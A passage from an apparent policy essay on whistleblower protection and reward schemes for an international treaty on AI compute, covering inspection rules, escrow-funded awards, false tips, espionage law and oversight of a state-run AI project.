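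The treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives about compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which could undermine the protection. Another clause tells the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but a detailed report can identify its author even without a name. A Chinese scientist who reported a Chinese project, or an American who reported an American one, would in effect be informing the government they had accused. The treaty should let the technical body withhold a report from the country it concerns.

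The second problem is that inspectors can visit a suspected site only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own sites. Blocking one would look suspicious, but the whistleblower would have taken the risk without getting the violation confirmed.

### A scientist in a secret state project

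Suppose a government has signed the treaty but is secretly training a banned model on 20,000 chips. At the 2025 price, the chips alone cost about $625 million. A scientist who works for the government knows where the data centre is and has a family in the same country.

The award cannot depend on a fine, because the violating government may never pay one. Szilard had his own government pay, which makes sense only if its leaders want to find the violation. Rotblat describes another version of Szilard's plan, in which the accused government pays the $1 million and gets it back if the information proves false. A government that is cheating could refuse to pay. The treaty could avoid this by making each country deposit money with a neutral bank when it joins, much as a shipowner posts a bond before a detained ship leaves port. If the United States and China each deposited $100 million, a $10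 million award could come from the violator's deposit. A common fund would have to pay for reports of violations by countries too poor to make a large deposit.

The size of the award needed depends heavily on secrecy. Suppose being identified would do the scientist and the family harm equivalent to losing $20 million, and the chance of being identified is 30%, so the expected loss is $6 million. If a report has a 40% chance of leading to payment, a purely self-interested scientist needs an award of more than $15 million. If a safer way to report cuts the chance of being identified to 5%, the threshold falls to $2.5 million. No sum really measures the harm of a relative's imprisonment, but the comparison suggests that the parties to a treaty should fund secure reporting before they raise the award.

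Baker and colleagues warn that ordinary secure messaging may fail if the government is filming its staff or has tampered with their computers. They propose that countries regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectorate controls. All of them would go for the same length of time, so a visit would reveal nothing about who had talked. Inside, employees could read their employer's statements about their work and say whether those statements were true.

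This would work well for staff at declared sites, but our scientist works at an undeclared one, so the government would leave the scientist's name off the list. Inspectors could look for researchers who have stopped publishing or changed jobs without explanation, as Rotblat suggested for nuclear scientists. Builders, electricians and chip suppliers may also know the site exists, and they are harder for the government to isolate.

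Once the scientist has reported, the inspectorate needs facts it can check, such as the site's location and power supply. If the Council approves an inspection, the draft treaty gives the country 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials from another country may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. The country could not remove 20,000 chips unnoticed in a day, but it could delete files. The inspectors could therefore probably confirm that the data centre existed but might not learn what it had been used to train.

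Baker and colleagues would limit rewards to claims that someone can independently confirm, which would leave the scientist with nothing if the government refused the inspection. They note that a treaty could define refusal as itself a violation. It could then pay part of the award if a country turns away inspectors but satellite images or other intelligence support the report. Paying for every refusal would be a mistake, because people could earn money by naming military bases that any country would want to close to foreigners.

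Protecting the scientist's family is the hardest part. Asylum helps people who have already left, and a government that is breaking the treaty will not willingly let them go. Portnoy raised the same objection to the Cold War proposals, that a hostile government could stop an informant from leaving and from receiving the reward. The safest course for the scientist is to report while the whole family is abroad, or to report anonymously and collect the award after they have left. The inspectorate would have to be willing to hold the award for years, because sudden wealth could also reveal the source.

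### Why the home state may call it espionage

The home government will see the scientist as having sold information about a national security project to foreigners. Portnoy notes that both the United States and the Soviet Union had laws that punished such disclosures severely. The draft treaty forbids prosecution, but courts in many countries will apply their own secrecy laws unless the legislature has changed them. Rotblat therefore wanted every member to make reporting a right and a duty in its national law. Reporting to the inspectorate would then no longer be treason, but a government could still prosecute the whistleblower for something else.

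Szilard argued that someone who looks for violations on behalf of a foreign government differs from a spy, because the country being searched also benefits from proving that it has kept its word. This is a good reason for an honest government to accept such a program, but it gives no protection from a government that has something to hide.

Limits on what insiders may disclose are more practical. Baker and colleagues would let the parties agree on these limits in advance. An employee could describe a violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. The parties could also agree on what inspectors may ask, so that staff could tell their own government if inspectors were seeking trade secrets. A scientist who stayed within the disclosure limits would have a better defence, and other countries could more easily grant asylum without seeming to reward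 theft.

### Planted tips and severe punishment

Paying only for confirmed tips discourages people who lie for money, but not governments that plant false tips for other reasons. A rival might want to get inspectors into a military site. A violator might plant several false tips about itself so that inspectors find nothing and stop believing reports about it. Rotblat raised the second possibility in connection with nuclear weapons.

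This tactic is more effective because the draft treaty allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year, unless the Council changes the limit. Suppose the inspectorate receives 200 plausible tips about one country and only one is true. If it chose 20 at random, it would have a 10% chance of inspecting the right site. If it first used satellite images and power records to rule out 160 of the false tips, the chance would rise to 50%.

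Portnoy proposed a similar filter, in which a rival power would compare each tip with its own intelligence. The accused government would then have to explain any tip that still looked serious, or face sanctions if it could not. As a precedent, Portnoy cited the European Commission on Human Rights, which had rejected about 95% of some 4,600 applications without asking governments to comment. But the Commission could dismiss many complaints from the written applications alone, whereas finding out whether a building contains chips takes evidence beyond the tip itself. Sending every tip to a rival could also reveal legitimate military secrets.

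Rotblat would have disregarded anonymous reports to keep out hoaxes. In a country that imprisons whistleblowers, this would exclude most people with something to report. The inspectorate could instead treat an anonymous tip as a lead and judge it by the evidence that comes with it.

Threats of sanctions for retaliation also have little effect on a government that already risks sanctions for building the data centre. Portnoy expected people to do nothing when their government sends contradictory signals, as it does when the law requires reporting and the police punish it. In the harshest states, awards are therefore more likely to attract people outside the government's reach, such as former staff who have emigrated and foreign suppliers. Some of these suppliers could earn an award if Congress passed the bill on smuggled AI chips.

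### When the government runs the only leading project

Now suppose there is no treaty, and one government runs or backs the world's most advanced AI project. An employee discovers that officials have hidden a failed safety test from the legislature or are using the model to spy illegally on political opponents.

Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the fine makes no sense for a state project, because a government that fined its own project would only move public money from one account to another. The agency that would normally pay the whistleblower may also have ordered the violation, and secrecy law may forbid the whistleblower to describe it to anyone else. Since the project has no serious competitor, an employee who loses this job may have nowhere else to do the same work.

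People sometimes report secret agencies without being paid. In 43% of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, the organisation at fault was part of a government, and 20% of the cases concerned intelligence. Three involved the US National Security Agency. Because the sample consists of famous cases, it can't be used to estimate how common such reporting is.

Someone outside the project would have to decide on the award and pay it. Each of the four obvious candidates has a serious weakness.

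| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Can hear secret evidence and approve money | The majority may support the project |
| Court | Can order payment against the government's wishes | The government may withhold the evidence |
| Independent fund | Has the money before any dispute begins | Cannot judge secret evidence without legal access |
| Foreign partner | Does not depend on the violator | The home state will probably call it espionage |

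A legislative committee that already oversees intelligence agencies is the most natural place to report. Its members can lawfully receive secrets and question officials. But a committee controlled by the governing party may suppress the report. A legislature that has to approve each award separately can also refuse to pay later, which was a weakness of the original American anti-money-laundering program.

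Courts are more independent, but they need a law to apply, and the False Claims Act would help little. If officials knew about the failed test and approved the project anyway, the contractor may not have deceived anyone in government. The Justice Department could also ask the judge to dismiss the suit. A new law could let a judge read the evidence in private and order a fixed award, though judges tend to defer to governments on national security.

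An independent fund could provide the money for rewards, but its trustees would need security clearances and a right to see the project's records to verify a report. The government could obstruct both. A private charity could start such a fund without a new law, but employees who gave it classified information might go to prison.

A foreign partner is the least attractive place for most insiders to report. Even a close ally will look like a hostile intelligence service if it pays for another country's secrets, and the employee would probably have to leave their country permanently. Reporting to a foreign partner becomes more realistic if the two governments have agreed in advance to accept reports about each other's projects, with the same limits on disclosure that Baker and colleagues propose for a treaty.

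The best arrangement would probably combine the first three. When it first approved the project, the legislature would put money into an independent fund and set a fixed award, perhaps $5 million. A committee with members from both government and opposition, or an inspector with security clearance who answers to it, would investigate each report. If either side of the committee judged the report well founded, the fund would have to pay, and an employee whom the fund refused could appeal to a judge. A fund of $50 million would cover ten awards, a small sum compared with the cost of a leading AI project. The legislature would have to create the fund early, while it still controls the project's budget and before officials have anything to hide.
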